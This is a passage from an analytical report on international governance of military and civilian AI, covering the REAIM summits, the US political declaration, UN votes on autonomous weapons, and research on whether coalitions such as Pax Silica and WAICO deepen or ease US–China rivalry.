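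Inspections can make cheating less attractive than holding back. Suppose the two agree to hold back, and inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, early enough for the other side to deploy too. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q* on average, or 4 − 3*q*. That is less than the 3 from holding back if *q* is above one third, so inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

Inspections might catch very few violations involving autonomous weapons. A drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that does not, and an army could change the software after the inspectors leave. A News notes that even after an attack, public information does not always show how far a human was involved. Better inspections would need access to code and combat data, which would also show a rival where the weapons are weak.

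Admitting more states to an agreement does not raise *q*. Even if fifty other states signed, the two powers would still have the same reason to distrust each other. Military AI is therefore a harder test for an open coalition than places on training courses or shared research, where one member's gain need not threaten another.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Each summit ends with a non-binding document that governments can endorse at the time or later.

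| Summit | Governments attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Roughly 80 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Sources differ on China's position in 2023. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, excludes China from the countries that endorsed the Hague and Seoul documents. However, the report seems to merge the two summits, because it describes a single outcome under the Seoul document's name. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, says the A Coruña document was the first that neither the US nor China endorsed. The hosts did not invite Russia to The Hague, so the summits were not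 open to every military power.

The Hague text mostly called for more discussion and responsible use. The Seoul text was more specific and called for governments to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but that principle was probably not the main obstacle, because two months later the Chinese and American presidents jointly affirmed a very similar one.

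At A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing and operator training. One principle encouraged states to share information on their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal. The opening paragraph of the document, REAIM (2026), also states that military AI can help protect civilians and keep personnel out of danger.

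Even so, some governments found it too concrete to endorse, according to Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process. This fits the trade-off between breadth and depth, but The Straits Times reports that tension between the United States and Europe also made some countries wary of signing anything jointly. The American refusal followed a change of government in Washington, so the wording does not explain the whole decline.

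The endorsers come from more than one camp. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists NATO members and Japan, but also Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China, and at least three WAICO signatories (Georgia, Kenya and Senegal). A summit hosted by middle-sized states can therefore attract third states without either leading power. RSIS doubted in February that there would be a fourth summit, but one is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

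### The American declaration

At the first REAIM summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It asks states to review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, define what each system is for, and test it throughout its life. It also says personnel should learn the system's limits so they do not trust it too readily, and should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A revised version in November 2023 dropped a line on human control of nuclear weapons.

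By late 2024, 58 states, including the United States, had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Most were American allies and partners, and China and Russia had not endorsed it. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups to compare how they test and oversee their military AI systems.

The United States, which wrote the declaration, had to change little to follow it. The Pentagon had updated its own rules on autonomous weapons a month before the launch, and they already required testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The declaration could have added more for smaller armed forces that had no such rules.

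The declaration also depended on American diplomats to recruit states and organise the work, so an election could weaken it. The Trump administration does not seem to have formally withdrawn from it, but since January 2025 the United States has voted against UN resolutions on military AI and declined to endorse the A Coruña text. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October 2026 the United States told a UN committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain. Endorsers can still follow the declaration at home, but they can no longer assume that the United States will press others to do so.

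### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. All UN members sit on the committee, and the full Assembly votes on its draft resolutions several weeks later.

| Year | What the resolution sought | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
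| 2024 | Informal talks in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Completed elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, the United States and three others |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States |

Small changes in these totals mean little, because they depend on which states are present to vote. The 2023 resolution got 152 votes in the full Assembly, twelve fewer than in committee. In 2024 the number rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the full Assembly, and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on an online forum, names five countries whose votes account for the difference. In 2025 the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous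 weapons systems* (2025).

Support held steady as the resolutions became more ambitious. Governments voted to collect opinions in 2023, and by 2026 they were voting for negotiations. The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the next two.

The votes do not fully follow bloc lines either. In 2026 the United States voted with Russia, Belarus and North Korea, while many of its European allies voted the other way and China abstained. In The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". China can say this without having to accept such an instrument while other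 powers are blocking one.

Separate resolutions deal with military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first in 2024, and the UN General Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Only Russia and North Korea voted no, so the United States and China were on the same side. A follow-up in 2025, which scheduled three days of exchanges in Geneva, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes that year's texts as pioneering efforts to understand the technology's consequences. They did not restrict any weapon, so the United States was opposing the UN's involvement more than any particular limit.

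A 2025 resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons had far less support, with 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted no. Six of these nine have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to. Having nuclear weapons predicted a no vote better than belonging to a bloc did. The same division appeared in late 2026, when 75 states called for human control of nuclear weapons at a conference of the treaty that bans them. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, ETV Bharat (2026) reported.

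### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia. Separate protocols to the treaty restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty. The rule also weakens proposals that nobody formally blocks, because drafters soften them in advance to satisfy the most reluctant government.

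In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners accused leading countries of stalling. Governments brought very different plans to the November review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted them finished within a year, while the United States proposed a five-year process toward a non-binding text.

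The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

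The United States made concessions, since it got neither the five-year timetable it wanted nor a promise that the result would be non-binding. But it can recover everything it gave up, because in 2028 it or any other party can again refuse a binding protocol.

States that support negotiations could get around the block in two ways. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, currently 65, have the UN convene a negotiating conference open to all states. There seem to be enough votes, since 163 of the UN's 193 members backed negotiations in October 2026. Even if all 30 of the others belong to the convention, more than 90 of its parties voted in favour. The General Assembly could also start talks by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

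An agreement reached by either route would bind only the states that joined it. Supporters have so far preferred a slow process that includes the United States, Russia and China to a faster one that those countries might ignore. Backing a resolution is also easier than forcing a conference on a major ally.

### Which design drew both rivals?

| | American declaration | REAIM summits | UN weapons convention |
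|---|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the text | Mainly the United States | The hosts, after consultations | All parties, by consensus |
| Did both the US and China take part? | No, China never endorsed it | Both endorsed only the 2023 text | Yes, both are parties |
| Is Russia included? | No | Russia did not endorse any of the texts | Yes |
| Can one state block the result? | No, but it can decline to endorse | No, but it can decline to endorse | Yes |
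| Result by late 2026 | Voluntary measures with 58 endorsers | Three voluntary documents | Agreed elements and a mandate to 2028 |

The UN convention has kept the United States and China in the same talks the longest, probably mainly because it works by consensus. Neither has to accept anything, so both can stay at little risk. The convention is therefore useful for keeping contact, but attending is weak evidence that a power is willing to limit itself. The summits had no veto, and they lost the support of China and then the United States as their texts became more specific. The American declaration had the most practical content at the start, but China has little reason to sign a text written by its rival.

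There is little evidence that any of the three initiatives has changed what armed forces do on the battlefield. Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones against Ukraine. Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña principles, while its defence industry is pushing to develop autonomous drone swarms. These positions are compatible because the principles rule out little and do not prohibit such swarms. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing use of autonomous weapons in several wars. WAMC is more cautious and reports that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select cases.

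The effects might be hard to see even if they exist. An army that adds a legal review or cancels a risky project has no reason to announce it, and the American working groups compared this kind of internal practice. Still, a government that wanted credit for its restraint could publish its new rules and say which declaration prompted them.

### Are norms without the main powers empty?

Critics of broad agreements argue that states with no advanced weapons give up nothing by promising restraint, while the states that have them stay out. On this view, 163 votes for negotiations are a poor guide to future wars if the United States, Russia and Israel vote no and China abstains. Such an agreement could even do harm if it restrained only careful armed forces.

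People who defend agreements that lack the major powers usually cite the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, its 1996 protocol restricted mines without banning them. Canada and other dissatisfied governments then negotiated a full ban outside the convention, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. But members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that had made such mines stopped. In 2014 the United States, though still outside the treaty, limited its own use of the mines to the Korean peninsula.

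A 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same path and has more than 110 members. The three largest military powers stayed out of that one too. Still, the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, saying the political climate made it hard to get foreign sales approved. A ban can therefore make a weapon harder to produce and sell, even for governments and companies that never accepted the ban.

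The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined the weaker 1996 protocol, so the powers that rejected the ban are still bound by some rules on mines. The convention also banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had deployed them widely, and the three largest powers all accepted the laser ban. Consensus can produce binding law when the main powers do not think they need a weapon, but they clearly think they need military AI.

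The comparison between landmines and military AI has limits. Mines were old, cheap and of modest value to a great power, whereas armed forces expect AI to speed up decisions across the whole battlefield. Mines are also physical objects that inspectors can count and destroy, but a state could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons by changing a setting and later change it back.

The mine ban has also come under strain where members face a rival that stayed out. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all belonged to the landmine treaty for more than a decade, but they then left because they feared a Russian attack and concluded that the treaty restrained them and not Russia. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. *First Committee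 Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) records governments' alarm at the UN about the erosion of international law.

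## When does a new coalition make rivalry worse?

A new coalition can worsen rivalry between blocs in four ways. Outsiders may found a coalition of their own, and a rival may mistake a defensive grouping for an offensive one. Each state that joins may leave those still outside worse off, so undecided states hurry to one side or the other. Finally, a coalition that forbids dual membership can cut the ties that third states keep with both blocs. AI coalitions are too new to show how often any of this happens, so most of the evidence comes from military alliances and trade agreements.

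### Outsiders found a counter-coalition

States often challenge one international institution by using another. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe two ways of doing so. Dissatisfied states can move their business to an existing body with more favourable rules, or they can create a new one. Both follow the same steps:

1. A group of states dislikes an institution's rules and cannot change them from within.
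2. The group has an outside option, meaning another institution it could use or the means to build one.
3. The existing institution fails to adapt, either because its members doubt that the group will really leave or because someone with a veto blocks the change.

If an excluded group has no outside option, the old institution carries on as before. If the group can credibly threaten to use one and nobody vetoes reform, the institution adapts and the group doesn't need a rival body. Exclusion alone therefore doesn't produce a counter-coalition, which also needs a founder with resources. Many poorer countries had been missing from the main AI initiatives for years before WAICO appeared, and it appeared when China offered to lead it.

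Open membership and equal votes do not prevent such challenges. In the 1980s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad, but developing countries were pushing for weaker standards at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote. The United States and other rich countries moved the issue into the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. Developing countries accepted the resulting 1994 agreement because they would have lost the tariff cuts if they had refused. An open AI coalition could provoke a similar response if its majority adopted rules that a leading power disliked and could not block.

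Sometimes a challenge improves the older institution. The UN Security Council used to make states freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda, without giving those people a hearing. It made only minor changes until 2008, when the EU's highest court struck down the European regulation that carried out the sanctions. The Security Council then appointed an ombudsperson to review cases. From 2011, the committee in charge of the list needed a consensus to overrule her recommendation to remove a name. This process had removed 26 people from the list by 2013, and the committee had refused three requests.

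Morse and Keohane offer a concept rather than a tested theory, and they chose cases in which a challenge took place. Their work explains how dissatisfied states respond, but it cannot show how often they do so or whether the new body makes relations worse. WAICO lets its members join other organisations, so its existence alone adds little to bloc rivalry. Incompatible technical standards would add more, because suppliers might have to choose which bloc's market to build for.

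### A defensive grouping looks like a threat

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) applies this idea to alliances. In Snyder's model, no state is aggressive, but none can be sure of the others' intentions. The states are about equally strong, and once a war starts there is no time to find allies. They would all be just as safe, with fewer burdens, if nobody formed an alliance. But a state that waits might end up facing a hostile alliance alone, so they all look for allies and divide into rival camps.

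The assumption about time fits AI hardware fairly well. A chip factory takes years to build, so a government cannot wait for a crisis before looking for a second supplier.

Once there are two camps, each has to choose whether to be firm or conciliatory without knowing what the other wants. If both are firm, each takes the other's behaviour as proof of hostility. Snyder calls this an insecurity spiral.

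A numerical example shows how a new coalition could start one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival only wants to protect itself, and that it will stay conciliatory as long as this figure is above 50%. The rival then forms an exclusive coalition. The government believes that a purely defensive state would do this 40% of the time and an expansionist one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its estimate that the rival is defensive falls to

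(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.4

and it switches to firmness. Now suppose that the rival instead forms a coalition that accepts outside inspectors, which the government thinks a defensive state would do 80% of the time and an expansionist one still 90%. The estimate falls only to 57%, and the government stays conciliatory. A coalition is most provocative when an aggressor would find its design attractive and a merely worried state would not.

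A government can see that its alliances are provoking a rival and still be unable to change course. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, realised that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. According to Snyder, he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. Snyder expected two superpowers to find conciliation easier, since neither depends so heavily on its allies. That reasoning applies only partly to AI, because the United States needs its partners' minerals and chipmaking equipment.

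The model does not apply if one side really is expansionist. In that case, an alliance against it is sensible, and conciliation may invite more demands. Snyder himself notes that some historians think Germany wanted war in 1914. People often disagree about whether Pax Silica needlessly alarms China because they disagree about what China wants.

A coalition can also provoke a rival that understands it correctly. Benson and Smith (2021) point out that forming or enlarging an alliance is one of the largest shifts of power in international relations, and that NATO pooled the defences of 30 countries at the time. States that foresee such a shift may act to stop it while their position is still strong. A government that expected a coalition to cut off its chip supply could stockpile chips, or restrict its own mineral exports, before the new controls took effect. The most dangerous period may therefore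 be between a coalition's announcement and the day its measures start to work.

### Do military alliances deter attacks or provoke them?

Researchers have tested these ideas on two centuries of military alliances and still disagree. Most count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Few of these disputes become wars.

Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argued that alliances matter because they show a potential attacker who else would fight, so their effect should depend on what the allies have promised. Using treaty terms from 1816 to 1944, she found that states were less likely to start disputes with countries whose allies had promised to defend them, and more likely to start disputes when their own allies had promised to join an attack or to stay neutral.

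In *Do Alliances Really Deter*, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) compared conflict before and after a state formed a defensive alliance. They divided the data into ten-year periods and recorded whether the state formed an alliance in the fifth year. The results changed with the arrival of nuclear weapons, according to a summary in Chicago Policy Review, *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015).

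| Period | Militarized disputes after a defensive alliance formed | Wars after a defensive alliance formed |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | More likely | More likely |
| 1945–2000 | Less likely | No less likely |

Leeds and Johnson's reply, *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017), showed that the deterrent effect survived many of Kenwick and colleagues' changes to the research design. They argued that the change that did matter suited a test of whether alliances are a step toward war, but not a test of deterrence.

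Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers made different comparisons. Leeds compared states that had a defensive ally with states that did not, regardless of how old the alliance was. Kenwick and colleagues compared the years just before and after a state gained a defensive ally. Both could be right if a new alliance raises tension for a few years and then deters attacks for decades, and Leeds and Johnson accept that the two theories may be compatible. For AI coalitions, the years just after founding are what matter now.

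*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* reanalyses the data used by both sides of the debate and concludes that each included cases that could not settle the question. Its results suggest that alliances provoke conflict only when the states involved have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when there is such a history. The United States and China have a long record of disputes, so on this evidence a new grouping would be more likely to deter conflict than provoke it.

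Not every test finds an effect. In *Alliances and War*, an online textbook chapter, Williams found no significant relationship between defensive alliances and conflict, in either direction, in a simple analysis of the years 1816 to 2014. He suspects his measure was too broad because it counted every defensive treaty, whereas Johnson and Leeds had earlier left out treaties that could not have influenced a particular attacker, such as secret ones. Williams concludes that researchers should ask when alliances deter instead of whether they do.

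None of these studies covers agreements like Pax Silica or WAICO, whose members do not promise to fight for each other. Leeds's distinction may still be useful. A promise to replace supplies that a rival cuts off resembles a defence pact, because it takes effect only if the rival acts first. A promise to join export controls against the rival is closer to an offensive pact. If the analogy holds, an AI coalition built around replacing supplies should cause less alarm than one built around export controls, though nobody has tested this.

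### Staying out becomes more expensive

The economist Richard Baldwin proposed the domino theory of trade agreements in 1993. When two countries remove tariffs on each other's goods, exporters in a third country lose sales to competitors that no longer pay those tariffs. Those exporters press their own government to sign an agreement too. That agreement takes sales from exporters somewhere else, who then put the same pressure on their government.

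*Contagious FTAs* (Jaimovich and Baldwin, 2010) tests the theory on free trade agreements signed up to 2005, when 1,134 deals between pairs of countries were in force or due to take effect. It uses an index of how much each country stood to lose, which rose when the country's trading partners signed agreements with others and gave more weight to partners that bought more of its exports. Chile, for example, should care more about a US agreement with Mexico than the United States cares about a Chilean agreement with Brazil.

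The index explained well which countries signed trade agreements. Other explanations, such as slow progress in world trade talks or the spread of democracy, usually worked when the researchers tested them alone, but their effects weakened or disappeared once the researchers added the index. This is fairly strong evidence that fear of losing markets spreads trade agreements.

A coalition can gain members without worsening rivalry. Jaimovich and Baldwin thought their results made the growth of trade agreements look more benign, as long as governments still treated WTO rules as the norm and their own deals as exceptions. The danger is greater when two coalitions compete and a state cannot join both. Each new member then gives its trading partners more to lose by being on the other side, and the states divide into two groups.

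For this to happen with AI, outsiders must lose something when others join. The planned Pax Pass might have that effect, since a manufacturer outside Pax Silica could wait longer at customs than a competitor inside it. Most of what WAICO offers would not, because training officials in member countries, for example, hardly leaves outsiders worse off.

Membership figures do not yet show that each new member pushes others to join. If each new member increased the disadvantage of staying out, membership should have grown faster as the coalitions got larger, but both seem to have almost stopped growing after August 2026. This is an early test, since neither coalition has yet delivered many benefits that it could withhold from non-members.

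### Third states lose their ties to one side

An exclusivity condition makes third states choose between the blocs. Those that choose one may stop carrying goods, investment and information between the two, which leaves each bloc with less to lose from a confrontation. This happens only if the third states connected the blocs in the first place and the condition changes what they do.

Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2024), who worked together at the International Monetary Fund, measured how far the blocs have separated in *Changing Global Linkages*. They used a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries should trade given features such as their size and the distance between them. They compared pairs of countries in opposing blocs with pairs in the same bloc, before and after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to Gourinchas, trade in goods between blocs fell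 by roughly 12% more than trade within them, and foreign direct investment by roughly 20% more. In a later version of the paper, Gopinath and colleagues also found significant declines in cross-border financial investment.

These are relative figures. If trade within a bloc and trade between blocs both started at 100, and trade within the bloc grew to 110, then trade between blocs at 12% below that level would be about 97. It would have fallen by only 3%. In 2024 the researchers still considered the fragmentation relatively small.

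Goods can also move between blocs through third countries. In a follow-up study using a decade of data on individual industries, Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2025) found that when a country's exports faced new trade restrictions, companies moved production to third countries whose exports faced few. Investment was dividing along geopolitical lines, but some of it was going to these "connectors". The fall in direct trade therefore probably overstates how far the blocs have separated, since a Chinese part that reaches the United States inside a product assembled elsewhere is not counted as trade between blocs.

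Connectors soften the division between the blocs but do not make either bloc trust the other. A government that sees them as a loophole may close it, as the American chip rules of November 2026 did for computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. The trade totals are also weak evidence about AI, because the most advanced chips are such a small part of world trade that trade in them could split completely and barely change the totals.

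The evidence that hostility reduces trade is better than the evidence that keeping trade routes open prevents hostility. Chen theorises that a state's trade with a country's defence partners does more to discourage it from attacking that country than its trade with the country itself. If so, ties through third parties could matter a great deal. But Choi's *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* argues that Chen's evidence does not support the theory, partly because that evidence does not deal with war itself.

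### Cause or symptom?

States tend to form coalitions when they already expect trouble, so rivalry and new coalitions would appear together even if coalitions had no effect. Suppose a country faces two disputes in the five years before it joins an alliance and three in the five years after. The alliance's effect is the difference between those three disputes and the number the country would have faced without it, which nobody can observe. If the threat was growing and the country would have faced five disputes alone, the alliance prevented two, but if it would have faced only one, the alliance caused two.

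Researchers can compare a country that joined a coalition with similar countries that stayed out, but they would need to know how threatened each government felt before it decided whether to join. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this but, according to Chicago Policy Review, acknowledged that they had not fully solved the problem and could not draw causal conclusions.

Checking whether a coalition or a rival's hostility came first can mislead. If Benson and Smith are right that states respond to alliances in advance, hostility may rise before anyone signs. A researcher who dated the coalition from its signing would then mistake an effect of the coalition for its cause. It would be better to date it from the first credible report that governments were planning it.

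A rival's response is stronger evidence that a coalition made rivalry worse if it targets the coalition's own activities. If China restricted mineral exports to new Pax Silica members but not to similar countries outside, the coalition would be a likely reason. Researchers could also compare two similar states, one that joined and one that missed joining for an unrelated reason, such as an election that brought down its government. Official statements are weaker evidence, because a government can cite a rival coalition to justify something it already wanted to do.

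On the evidence so far, Pax Silica and WAICO look more like results of rivalry than causes of it. Trade between the blocs began to fall behind in 2022, the year the United States introduced sweeping controls on chip sales to China, and Pax Silica came more than three years later. Either coalition could still be making the rivalry worse. If only some governments receive the American warning about dual membership, researchers might one day test this by comparing them with the rest. But Washington would probably warn the states closest to China, and their relations with the United States may have been going to deteriorate anyway.

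### The case for exclusive coalitions

Supporters of exclusive coalitions can acknowledge these risks and still think them worth taking, above all to protect sensitive technology. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 40% with 10 members and about 86% with 38. Choosing members carefully reduces both their number and the chance that each one leaks. This argument doesn't depend on a rival's current intentions, because a rival that is peaceful today would still have a stolen chip design if it became hostile later.

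However, this argument supports restricting access more strongly than restricting membership. A coalition could limit chip designs to a few members while sharing safety standards and training with any state that wanted them.

Exclusive coalitions may also deter coercion. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that a group of states can discourage challengers only if the challengers can tell who belongs to it. A potential challenger can see what it would face when a strong and well-defined coalition defends the existing order, but this is harder to judge when some members also belong to the rival's coalition.

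China might stop selling rare earths to one coalition member to force a change of policy. If that member would lose 10 and its partners could replace supplies worth 7, its loss would fall to 3, and China might not think the attempt worthwhile. An exclusive coalition could make the partners' promise to help more believable, because its members have already chosen a side. But they would also need enough minerals to share, and expelling Kazakhstan would leave them with fewer.

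The last argument is that exclusion gives a rival a reason to bargain. The prospect of being left out helped bring the Soviet Union into the talks on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and developing countries into the 1994 patent agreement. China agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States in September 2026 while American chip controls were in force, but fear of an AI accident could explain that agreement just as well.

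In the nuclear and patent cases, the reluctant states could get what they wanted by agreeing. A rival that expects to be shut out whatever it does has no reason to make concessions and a strong incentive to build its own supply. China is already doing this with chips, so what the United States can offer will probably be worth less each year. If Washington and its partners want to use exclusion as leverage, they need to state, while China still wants the chips, the terms on which they would end it.

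## When does shared membership make rivalry milder?

Two rivals can belong to the same organisation for decades and remain rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the International Atomic Energy Agency. Political scientists have proposed several ways shared membership could still make a rivalry less dangerous, each of which requires the coalition to have something specific, such as inspectors or money.

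### How membership could ease rivalry

Members may learn more about each other's strength and intentions. War is costly, so two governments that knew how a war between them would end could usually both do better by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that governments sometimes fail to agree because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to mislead the other about them.

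Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both think the first state has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 50 from fighting (60 − 10) and the second expects 30 (40 − 10). Any deal that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is then at least as good for both as fighting. But if the first state puts its own chance at 80% and the second puts its own at 60%, they expect 70 and 50. No deal can give both that much, because the total is 120 and there is only 100 to divide. The states can disagree somewhat and still have a deal available, as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120%.

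An AI coalition could narrow this kind of gap by showing each power how capable the other's systems were. Both governments have reason to exaggerate some abilities and hide others, so the coalition could not rely on statements at meetings and would need inspections, or a secretariat with its own access to information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value AI safety talks for what Washington can learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to reveal less. Learning more can also worsen the rivalry if a government discovers that its rival is hostile or about to overtake it.

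Agreeing on technical facts requires less trust. If one government thinks developers could lose control of an advanced model and the other does not, the second may see any proposed limit as a trick to slow it down. A joint assessment makes that suspicion harder to sustain. It requires experts from both powers to meet and staff to write up what they agree on. The UN's scientific panel has both on a small scale. But governments that agree about a danger can still disagree about who should give something up to reduce it. American and Soviet scientists had similar views of what hydrogen bombs could do, and both governments kept building them.

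States that belong to a coalition with both rivals can carry messages, suggest compromises and refuse to support whichever side escalates, but only if neither rival makes them choose sides. A state can also mediate without sharing a coalition with the rivals. Algeria was able to carry the offers between Washington and Tehran that led to the release of the American hostages in 1981 mainly because both governments would deal with it.

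A coalition could also share the benefits of AI, so that a country loses less by coming second. Suppose the country that first develops a powerful system gains 10 and the runner-up gains 2. Skipping some safety tests would raise a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, but the added accident risk would lower its expected gain by 1. The better chance of coming first is worth 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6, which is more than 1, so the country skips the tests. If the coalition guaranteed the runner-up 6, that better chance would be worth only 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8, and the country would run the tests.

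Guaranteeing the runner-up a share of the revenue can make rivalry milder only if the runner-up believes the guarantee. A promise from whoever wins would be hard to trust, so the coalition needs money or computing power that its members control jointly. Even a believable guarantee would do little to reassure a government that fears military defeat, because a share of the revenue would not make up for being defeated.

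| Mechanism | What the coalition needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a rival | Inspections, or a secretariat with its own access to information | Members hide what matters, or learn something alarming |
| Agreeing on technical facts | Experts from both powers in the same room, and staff | The powers agree on the danger but not on who should act |
| Messages through common members | Third states that are free to work with both powers | The powers make them take sides, or do not trust them |
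| A smaller loss from coming second | Jointly controlled money or computing power | The powers care mainly about military advantage |

Pax Silica and WAICO each include only one of the United States and China, so American and Chinese experts cannot meet as fellow members in either. Kazakhstan, the only known member of both, could carry messages between them.

### Do states that share organisations fight less?

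Researchers have tested these ideas by comparing pairs of states year by year, using the same records of militarized disputes as the studies of alliances. In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), Bruce Russett, John Oneal and David Davis counted the organisations that both states in each pair belonged to. The title refers to Immanuel Kant's idea that representative government, trade and international organisation could together produce lasting peace.

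The sample ran from 1950 to 1985 and included only pairs of countries with a realistic chance of fighting, meaning neighbours and pairs with at least one major power. Pairs that belonged to more of the same organisations had fewer disputes, even after the researchers controlled for democracy, trade, alliances and relative power. The main weakness is that the count gives a body for coffee producers the same weight as NATO.

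Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom tried to correct this in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004). They also studied pairs of states, mostly during the Cold War, but sorted the organisations by how much they could do. The weakest had little more than meetings and a small secretariat. Others had a bureaucracy that carried out policy, and the strongest could mediate disputes, rule on them or punish members, for example by withholding loans.

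The number of shared memberships was a poor predictor of peace. Organisations with more developed structures and a security mandate did more to reduce disputes, though they worked less well when their members disagreed strongly. This fits the learning mechanism, because an organisation without staff or powers cannot find out much that members want to hide. However, governments tend to give strong powers to organisations they share with countries they already trust, so that trust may explain part of the apparent effect of structure.

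Memberships also give states unequal standing. In *Power Positions* (2006), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Alexander Montgomery treated shared memberships as a network and measured each state's position in it, using data from the late nineteenth century to the early 1990s. A state has high standing if it has many strong ties to others. They found that large differences in standing could make conflict between two states more likely, so a new organisation may improve relations between some pairs of members and worsen them between others. But well-connected states also tend to be rich and powerful, so it is hard to separate the effect of the network from the effect of power.

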